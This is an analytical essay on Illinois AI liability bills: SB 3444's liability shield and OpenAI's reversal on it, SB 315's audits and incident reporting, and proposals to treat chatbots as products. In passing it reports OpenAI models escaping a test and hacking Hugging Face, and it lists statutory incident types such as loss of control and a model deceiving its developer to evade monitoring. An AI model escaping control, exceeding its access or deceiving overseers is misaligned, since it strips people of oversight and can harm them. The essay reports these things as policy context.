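The bill also offered two alternatives for a developer that had produced a similar protocol. It could agree to follow the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for a European code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025. Or it could make an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models for research and testing and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly available models. A developer that chose the federal agreement had to certify it to the Illinois attorney general. A false certification would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty for it.

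The bill also treated a developer as complying if it already complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. If a court found that law similar enough, a company could have gained protection in Illinois by doing what California already required.

### The argument for a shield

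OpenAI's public case was mostly about consistency. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified for the bill, arguing that differing state requirements could cause friction "without meaningfully improving safety" and that state laws work best when they lead toward a federal system. According to PPC Land, spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither explained why a careless developer should be free from liability, though there are better arguments for that than the ones OpenAI gave.

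One argument for a conditional shield is that developers can't easily predict what a jury would call negligent. Surgeons and bridge builders can look to long-established practice, but nobody has agreed how many weeks a reasonable AI company would spend testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. A jury would decide after a disaster, when the need for the missing test would look obvious. With a statutory list of conditions, the company knows in advance what it has to do.

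Insurers have a similar problem because they have no past claims to go on. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that a lack of insurance could hold back the use of AI. With a shield, an insurer would no longer have to price a developer's negligence in a catastrophe. It would still have to guess whether a jury might call the same conduct reckless, so its exposure would be smaller but not fully predictable.

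The shield might also weaken deterrence less than it appears to. A developer that couldn't pay the full damages from the largest disasters has too little financial reason to prevent them, with or without a shield. If lawsuits deter this poorly in the worst cases, a state might reasonably give up some of them to get companies to publish safety plans they would otherwise keep private.

That trade would also need little enforcement. The developer would have to show that it qualified for protection, whereas a regulator has to find and prove violations. Victims' lawyers would have a strong incentive to look for ways the developer had failed to follow its published plan. A company facing billions of dollars in claims would also have a strong motive to keep good records.

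The shield would have given the companies most likely to need it little added incentive to publish, since California already required them to. The incentive would have mattered more for a developer outside California's law, or if other states had repealed or weakened their requirements.

The argument from consistency has a similar weakness, because SB 3444 would have done little to make a developer's liability predictable over the next ten years. An Illinois statute protects a developer only where Illinois law applies, and a catastrophe could injure people in many states, some of whom would sue at home under their own state's law. The bill would also have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. That would have avoided duplicate rules but ended the shield, and a federal law might not have included a new one.

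### The comparison with nuclear power

Congress has limited an industry's liability for catastrophes before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators carry private insurance, and a shared industry fund pays if an accident exhausts it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid roughly $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to PPC Land. The act also caps the industry's total liability, and a similarly predictable limit is the main attraction of a shield for AI developers.

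But nuclear operators gave up much more in return than SB 3444 asked of developers. Liability for a serious nuclear accident is strict, and the insurance provides money to pay victims. SB 3444 required no insurance and created no fund. If a developer had been negligent but not reckless, its victims would have received nothing from it.

The nuclear precedent therefore better supports a different bill. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme for AI modeled on Price-Anderson, but introduce it in stages. Its first recommendation is a federal database of AI incidents, to supply the loss data that insurers lack. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, suggested a simpler step to Politico, which is to require AI companies to carry insurance so that insurers have a reason to work out the risks.

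Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that a state can copy even the full nuclear bargain. Scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear accidents, he told Politico, but there is no comparable agreement about AI. If the government covered the largest losses without effective safety rules, companies would have less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem, because insurers can charge careless developers more, but only if they can tell which developers are careless.

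### Objections to the Illinois bill

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who studies AI liability, objected to the bill's standard of fault. She told Fortune that companies doing highly dangerous things are typically liable even if they didn't act intentionally or recklessly. She thought the bill set the bar "very low" for developers, because it would be very hard to prove that a company did something intentionally with AI (Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

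A defender of the bill could reply that courts reserve strict liability for a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives, and have not decided whether releasing an AI model belongs on it. The bill might therefore not deprive victims of a strict liability claim. They would still lose the ordinary negligence claim they could bring against almost any other business, so this reply answers only part of Lior's objection.

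Her point about proof is harder to answer. SB 3444 would have required developers to document their testing, which would have created some of the evidence that victims needed. If a company's tests showed that a model could help build a weapon and the company released it without safeguards, it would have trouble denying that it knew of the risk. But recklessness depends on what a company knew, and a company that did less testing would know less about its model's risks. The bill didn't specify how thorough the tests had to be.

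Weil mainly objected that the bill would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement, an approach he called "pretty indefensible". He has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would make developers more liable, and he told Politico that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about these risks.

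The argument that lawsuits deter badly in the worst cases is only a partial reply to him. Suppose a developer's limited assets keep its expected damages to $10 million a year. Even under ordinary negligence law, it won't spend $20 million a year on a precaution. But if a different precaution would remove the same danger for $5 million a year, the developer would save money by buying it. The bill's shield would have removed that incentive unless omitting the precaution was reckless, even though companies have the least excuse for omitting cheap precautions. The developer's published protocol would not have solved this, because the developer could have left the precaution out of it.

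Anthropic attacked the bill in similar terms. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection. A developer would still have been liable for reckless or intentional conduct, for smaller harms, and for any catastrophe if it had not met the conditions. Fernandez's concern about accountability was better founded, since a company that met every condition could have negligently caused a catastrophe and owed its victims nothing.

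Anthropic also trains frontier models, so it was opposing a protection that it could have used itself. That weakens any case for discounting its criticism on the grounds that it was OpenAI's competitor and was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have imposed duties on developers.

Under the bill's thresholds, if a negligent developer's model helped someone injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, all 99 could sue, but if there were 100 victims, none could recover for negligence. A cap on total damages, as in the nuclear scheme, would not abolish every claim once the harm passes a certain size. Defenders could say that any threshold produces hard cases and that companies find the largest losses hardest to insure, but a cap would also limit those losses.

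The definition of a frontier model also favored the biggest companies. Other AI safety bills use this kind of threshold to exempt small developers from burdens, but SB 3444 used it to decide who received the liability shield. A startup that spent $20 million on computing would probably have fallen below the threshold and remained liable for negligence in a catastrophe, while OpenAI could have escaped liability for a similar one despite being better able to pay.

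Public opinion appeared to be against the shield. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the rival bill, told Wired that 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll came from one side of the debate, and people who oppose an exemption may feel differently about one with conditions. Still, the result might have made legislators reluctant to defend the bill as written.

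### OpenAI's reversal

Cunningham was backing away from the shield five days after the hearing. On 14 April, Politico reported an email in which he said the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. He wrote that Illinois had a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence and that this would not change for AI.

OpenAI followed in mid-May, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety and a path toward national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the shield as an endorsement. The same week, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a revised version of SB 3261.

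Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, later said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Lehane conceded that OpenAI had endorsed more than it should have, which differs slightly from Niedermeyer's account attributing the misunderstanding to other people.

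There is some evidence for their explanation. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to California's governor asking for a "safe harbor" from the state's own AI rules for companies that follow federal and international frameworks. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay by nomadsvagabonds, calls the letter's proposal regulatory arbitrage, a way to choose the easiest rules. The proposal was for relief from regulation, but it closely resembles the EU and federal alternatives in SB 3444, so OpenAI had plausibly wanted those alternatives all along. OpenAI had also told Politico in April that it wanted a framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York, which SB 3444 lacked.

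The text of the bill makes the explanation hard to accept in full. SB 3444 required developers to publish a protocol and a transparency report only if they wanted the shield, and they could meet those conditions through the EU or federal alternatives instead. Without the shield, almost nothing in the bill would have had an effect. It is difficult to see how a company could support the rest of the bill while having no view on the shield, particularly when the bill was its own initiative.

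OpenAI was also slow to correct the record. Wired reported its support on 9 April, and within about a week Politico and Fortune had covered the liability dispute. OpenAI gave statements to all three, but none of the published remarks distanced it from the shield. A commenter on Transformer's article objected that OpenAI had testified for a bill containing a liability shield and was now presenting its silence about the shield as neutrality. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, welcomed the change but left open whether Lehane was "simply reading the room" or OpenAI had come to take the risks more seriously.

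The shield may also have been an opening bid. A reader of the Illinois news site Capitol Fax suggested this in a comment on *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), noting that people file bills with best-case wording to leave room to negotiate. Cunningham's email is consistent with this, since he expected the liability relief to shrink before a vote. If so, the shield was deliberate, and "oversight" is the wrong word for it.

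OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the change was more than a brief retreat. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July with both companies' endorsement (Zimmermann (2026), *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In August, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By summer, OpenAI was supporting stricter rules without asking for immunity in return, though neither step shows what it wanted in April.

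OpenAI had also found another way to pursue consistency. The California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". None of this required a shield for negligent developers, which weakens the reason OpenAI had given most often for supporting SB 3444.

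The full Senate never voted on the bill. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back on 22 May to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no later action. Unless lawmakers revive it, the bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

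## The case for disclosure and outside audits

Unlike SB 3444, a rival bill in the Illinois Senate would have required developers to publish safety plans and given them no protection from lawsuits in return. Courts would have decided under existing law who pays for any harm. Anthropic backed the rival bill in April 2026, and by the end of May both houses had passed a negotiated replacement.

### SB 3261 and HB 4705

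Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a suburban Democrat, introduced SB 3261 in the Illinois General Assembly on 3 February, a day before SB 3444, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). Representative Daniel Didech sponsored a House counterpart, HB 4705. Both bills were titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

The bill covered large frontier developers and large chatbot providers. A large frontier developer had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large chatbot provider had at least $25 million in revenue and offered a chatbot that children were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

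Both groups would have had to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". Frontier developers would have had to explain how they tested models for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they applied, how they protected unreleased model weights and how they managed the risks of models used only inside the company. Chatbot providers would have had to explain how they assessed and reduced risks to children. An outside auditor would have checked every year whether each large frontier developer was following its plan.

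SB 3261 also went beyond disclosure. It would have required frontier developers to write a plan that, if it worked, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and it would have barred them from releasing a model or using one internally if doing so would pose such a risk. The bill didn't define "unreasonable", so the attorney general and the courts would have had to decide how much risk of mass casualties was unreasonable.

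Frontier developers would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Chatbot providers would have had 15 days to report a child's death or injury. If a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have had to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

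### Harm to children

Fortune reported in April that SB 3261 would also create liability for harm to children, but the bill's text contains only duties and penalties.

The confusion may have come from the bill's definition of a child safety risk, which reads like a liability rule. It covers a foreseeable risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. But the bill used this definition only to determine what companies had to plan for and report.

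Suppose a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to injure herself, and she did. The bill would have required the company to report the incident. If it failed to, the attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 from a chatbot provider, or up to $1 million from a large frontier developer. The girl's family would have received nothing under the bill, which didn't mention private lawsuits. Illinois courts can infer a right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one, but only if injured people would otherwise lack an adequate remedy, and this family could already sue for negligence.

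The child-protection provisions also had a gap. The low revenue threshold suggests that the drafters wanted to reach smaller companies, such as makers of companion apps. But the bill defined child safety risks as arising only from chatbots run by the frontier developer that had trained the underlying model. A companion-app maker that licensed its model from another company could therefore have met the revenue threshold and still had no child safety risks to plan for or report under the bill's definition.

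### How SB 315 replaced it

Neither bill came to a floor vote. The House sent its version back to the Rules Committee on 27 March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*). In April, a Senate subcommittee held nearly 11 hours of hearings on dozens of AI bills (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*), while legislators negotiated privately with the companies.

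They put the result into SB 315, a placeholder bill that had been in the Senate since January 2025. On 11 May 2026, Edly-Allen filed an *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that replaced the whole text. The new version had the same title as an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*. Both were called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. SB3312 also required developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency.

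Edly-Allen attributed her switch to "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). Moore doesn't report whose red lines they were, so it is hard to know which company, if any, insisted on each change.

The negotiators dropped the child protection plans. SB 316, another bill in the same Senate package, covered part of this subject by requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The negotiators also dropped the ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk, the requirement that a plan be good enough to prevent such risk, and the attorney general's power to update the bill's definitions as the technology changed.

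SB 315 shortened SB 3261's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, but it also narrowed what developers had to report. SB 3261 covered any theft of a frontier model's weights, while SB 315 covers a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer might not have to tell Illinois until someone had used the copy to hurt people.

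### Why both companies supported it

OpenAI's main reason was again uniformity, which Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, stressed in a statement to Moore's news service. SB 315 suited that aim better than SB 3261 because it was closer to the laws in California and New York. On the day the House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the bill and both states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

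Moore reports that Anthropic supported the stricter HB 4705 as well as SB 315. SB 315 still kept the outside audits, which neither of the other states required, and Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised its "enforceable accountability" when it passed. Anthropic had published its own safety framework since 2023, so a duty to publish one would require little new work from it and would also bind competitors that disclosed less. Its support wasn't necessarily insincere, but it was less of a sacrifice than it might appear.

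Neither company had to accept new liability to injured people. OpenAI had given up the liability shield, and Anthropic could support the bill without risking a new kind of lawsuit.

### The votes and late changes

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All five senators who voted against it were Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in Chicago on 6 July with Anthropic's representatives present, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

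The bill changed considerably between the first negotiated text and the Senate vote. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that late amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, the nonprofit that had opposed SB 3444. The amendments specified who could be an auditor and what an audit had to include.

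A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, delayed the frameworks and audits until 2028 and stated that the act created no private right of action. It also let a company remove trade secrets and material affecting its cybersecurity, public safety or national security from any audit report the attorney general requested. The 11 May text had let the company remove only what federal law required it to remove.

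### What SB 315 requires

The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is built around catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
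- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The "single incident" requirement excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, the total would exceed the casualty threshold, but no single incident would. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form from sources other than AI models.

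From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover how they decide a model is dangerous, what they do about it, how they secure unreleased weights and who in the company makes sure staff follow the rules. They must review the framework every year, and if they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

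Other duties begin in 2027. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the emergency management agency a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

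Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. These incidents include thefts of weights that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The last category matters most for prevention, because a developer may have to report the deception before anyone is hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain incident reports under the state's freedom of information law, but from 2029 the agency must give the governor and legislature an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

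The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state, federal authorities or their managers about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee accuses a director, that director doesn't see the report.

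### How the audits work

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model scores above a set level. The auditor can ask for the test records. If the developer released a model after running only half the tests, the auditor must describe that deviation, if material, and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the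 framework have real authority.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It must keep the complete version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. It can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but could slow a thorough audit.

Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers. Demand could grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though not all will belong to companies with enough revenue to need an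 audit.

### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It commits a violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or commission an audit, if it makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or if it breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the money goes into a fund that the attorney general's office uses.

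The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but the act sets no penalty if it doesn't.

The bar on private lawsuits appears to restrict employees less than other injured people. Crowell & Moring read it as not covering the whistleblower provisions, and employees can already sue over retaliation under Illinois's separate Whistleblower Act. SB 315 amended that act to protect people who report violations of the new law.

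### Differences from California and New York

Illinois was the third state to adopt this kind of law, after California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three finds these main differences:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 | Not required | Not required |
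| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration | Every year | Not required | Every two years |
| Start | 2027, with frameworks and audits in 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois also bars local governments from regulating frontier models, so Chicago, for example, can't add its own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this and the audits among the law's distinctive features.

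In practice, Illinois differs from California and New York mainly by requiring an outside auditor to examine developers' records. The other two states require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a company can comply by describing a very limited role for them.

### The argument for disclosure and audits

A lawsuit over a catastrophe can begin only after people have been hurt, and a developer may be unable to pay for all the damage. Edly-Allen said the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. If an auditor finds that a company has been skipping tests, the company can run them before anyone misuses the model.

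Disclosure and audits work only if they reveal problems in time. An annual audit might not find a skipped test until ten months after a model's release. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal problems sooner. A company that expects an audit also has a reason to follow its framework all year.

Audits also create the kind of internal evidence that Florida's prosecutors had to demand from OpenAI. Under SB 315, an auditor will already have examined how a company put its framework into practice and whether the people in charge had enough authority. Victims or prosecutors could ask a court to order the company to hand over the unredacted report, although it would cover only catastrophic risk.

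Published frameworks could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. If four of five large developers publish frameworks that require a certain test before release, the fifth will have trouble explaining why it skipped it. Disclosure would therefore make negligence verdicts easier to predict, which is one aim of a liability shield, without taking away anyone's right to sue.

### Objections to SB 315

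The most important weakness is that auditors will judge each company against a plan it wrote itself. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this when Pritzker signed it. He told Dougherty that an auditor could confirm that a company had done everything it promised, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." He called the law a huge step forward but wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves and whether they were ready for release.

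SB 3261 would have dealt with part of this problem by requiring plans that could prevent unreasonable risk. It would also have required auditors to identify any part of a plan too vague to check. SB 315 has neither provision, so a company can make an audit easier to pass by promising less. Publication limits this somewhat, though the risk of embarrassment is a weaker constraint than a legal minimum. Researchers, journalists and competitors can compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to explain why.

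By contrast, Ninia Linero of the industry group TechNet told a committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Didech replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, Schweikert reports. TechNet's objection would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe, but checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised requires much less judgment. The feature that Wisor criticizes therefore makes the audits more practical, at least until the field agrees on better standards.

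The auditors' independence is another concern, because the developer chooses and pays them. For years before Enron collapsed in 2001, Arthur Andersen approved the energy company's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from it. SB 315 bans financial interests between auditors and developers without specifying whether a consulting contract counts as one. Even without such a contract, an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason not to be too critical.

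The penalties may also be too small to change a company's decisions. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million, the company could pay the maximum penalty and keep most of the gain. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost sales, especially to business customers.

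Victims gain no new remedy either. If a developer ignores its framework and 200 people die as a result, the state can collect a penalty, but the victims' families have to rely on existing law. Supporters can answer that SB 315 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, whereas SB 3444 would have removed the families' negligence claims. That is a good reason to prefer SB 315, but it doesn't help a family if the courts decide that existing law gives them no claim. Legislators were willing to allow private lawsuits elsewhere in the package. Schweikert's account of SB 317, on customer-service chatbots, indicates that people who suffered damages from a violation could have sued the company.

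### Whether a violation could be evidence of negligence

SB 315 gives people no right to sue a developer simply for violating it, but Illinois law would generally let them sue for negligence and use the violation as evidence. In *Kalata v. Anheuser-Busch* (1991), the state's supreme court explained that violating a statute designed to protect life or property is prima facie evidence of negligence. A jury can find the defendant negligent on that basis, although the defendant can still show that it acted reasonably in the circumstances. The injured person must be someone the statute aims to protect, must have suffered the kind of harm it aims to prevent, and must show that the violation caused the injury.

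SB 315's lack of a private right of action shouldn't prevent plaintiffs from using a violation as evidence of negligence. In *Abbasi v. Paraskevoulakos* (1999), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to infer a right to sue under the state's lead poisoning statute because a child exposed to lead paint could already sue for negligence and use the violation as evidence. Illinois legislators explicitly ruled out such evidence in the state's seat belt law, which says that failing to wear a seat belt is not evidence of negligence, but SB 315 has no similar clause.

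A developer could argue that SB 315 is a law about paperwork, not the kind of safety law the court had in mind. That argument would be fairly strong for some violations. If a company forgot to list the languages its model supports, and the model later helped someone make a nerve agent, the omission would have nothing to do with the deaths. The argument would be much weaker if the company had promised to test whether the model would help with chemical weapons and then skipped the tests. The victims would still have to show that the tests would probably have revealed the danger and led the company to fix it.

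In such a case, SB 315 would give a company's framework more legal force than internal rules usually have. Courts are often reluctant to call a company negligent just because it broke its own rules, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. SB 315 makes following the framework a statutory duty. This helps victims, but it also gives companies another reason to promise less, since every specific commitment could become evidence against them.

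A favorable audit could help the defense in the same way. Complying with a statute doesn't usually prove that a company took reasonable care, so victims could argue that the framework itself was inadequate. They would then have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have done more than the auditor checked for.

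## The case for treating chatbots as products

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, often using records that only the developer holds. Product liability depends mainly on the product itself. If a car's fuel tank explodes in a minor collision, the injured driver can have an expert examine the tank and doesn't need to know what the engineers were thinking. Supporters of this approach want the same rule for chatbots.

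The usual justification is that a manufacturer can find and fix flaws more cheaply than its customers can, and can spread the cost of the remaining injuries across its customers by raising prices. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million paying subscribers and its defects cause $50 million of injuries a year. The company could cover that by charging each subscriber 50 cents more a year, while a single injury could ruin the family that suffers it.

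A person injured by a defective product can bring a strict liability claim in Florida without being a customer. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court allowed such a claim over a road grader that had hit a pedestrian while reversing. People shot by a ChatGPT user could rely on this rule if ChatGPT is a product and a defect in it caused their injuries.

### The tests for a defect

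Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. The risk-benefit test compares the design's dangers with its advantages. Many states also require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require this in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case in which it preferred the consumer-expectations test. Plaintiffs in Florida can still use an alternative design as evidence.

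OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Suppose a chatbot at first refuses to discuss methods of suicide with a teenager, but discusses them after three hours. Most parents would expect it to keep refusing, so the design probably fails the first test. Under the second test, the family's expert might propose a separate program that checks the whole conversation before each reply. If that program would block nine in ten of the dangerous replies, cost a cent per conversation and rarely interrupt a harmless one, a jury could easily find the original design defective. The answer would be less clear if the program also blocked thousands of people seeking help for a suicidal friend.

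Consumers have had decades to form expectations about cars, but only a few years to form them about chatbots. A company's advertising can supply some of those expectations. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and a parent who had read it would reasonably expect more protection than one who had not.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must normally show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. A warning about long conversations might lead a parent to limit a child's use of the chatbot. It would not stop a user who was already planning a murder, and his victims would never see it. This kind of claim therefore suits suicide and addiction cases much better than shootings.

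These tests make strict liability less strict than it sounds, because a jury that weighs risks against benefits and considers alternative designs is deciding much the same question as in a negligence case.

### Illinois HB 5044

Illinois legislators considered HB 5044, the Chatbot Provider Liability Act, which follows the liability section of a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns on privacy and technology. According to EPIC (2026), the bill would treat chatbots as products under product liability law and allow courts to hold providers strictly liable for harm their chatbots cause. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified for the bill on 4 May 2026.

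The Illinois attorney general's office also supported the bill. Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney general, told legislators that the office had reviewed real cases of harm caused by false information from chatbots, according to The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire*.

The same article notes that the bill as introduced didn't define harm, which matters for cases like Hokenson's. Product liability ordinarily covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, but not money a customer loses because the product works badly. If a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the resulting illness is the kind of harm it ordinarily covers. If a chatbot gives wrong tax advice and the user pays a $4,000 penalty, ordinary product law would probably leave the loss with the user. Because the bill left harm undefined,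 it might make the provider liable for that loss.

HB 5044 also leaves unclear whether a victim would still have to prove a defect. If a provider were liable for every harm its chatbot caused, it could owe damages for a correct answer that somebody misused. If "strictly liable" has its usual meaning in product law, the provider would pay only when the design or warnings were defective. The bill would then mainly prevent companies from arguing that chatbots aren't products.

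Williams testified less than four weeks before the scheduled end of the spring session. SB 315, which became law that summer, does not classify chatbots as products or make developers strictly liable.

### Charging developers for the risks they create

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444's shield, would go further than product law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers should bear the full cost of the risks they impose on others. He wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims wouldn't need to prove negligence or a defect.

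Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow because it asks whether a company skipped a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Sometimes nobody knows of a precaution that would make a system safe. A developer that took every known precaution and still released a dangerous model might win a negligence case. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm, so it would have a financial reason to delay the release or look for better precautions.

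Strict liability alone can't recover losses larger than a company can pay. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, he would let the court add punitive damages, beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $20 million accident, which the developer can afford. With ordinary damages, its expected liability for that accident is only $2 million. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability rises to about $102 million, which matches the expected harm from both events. The developer would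 then save money by removing the flaw for $50 million.

The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $100 million, and if it were 1 in 1,000, it would be $10 billion. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by that much. Weil can fairly reply that ordinary damages include nothing for the uncollectable risk, which is certainly too little, but a jury's guess could also be far too high.

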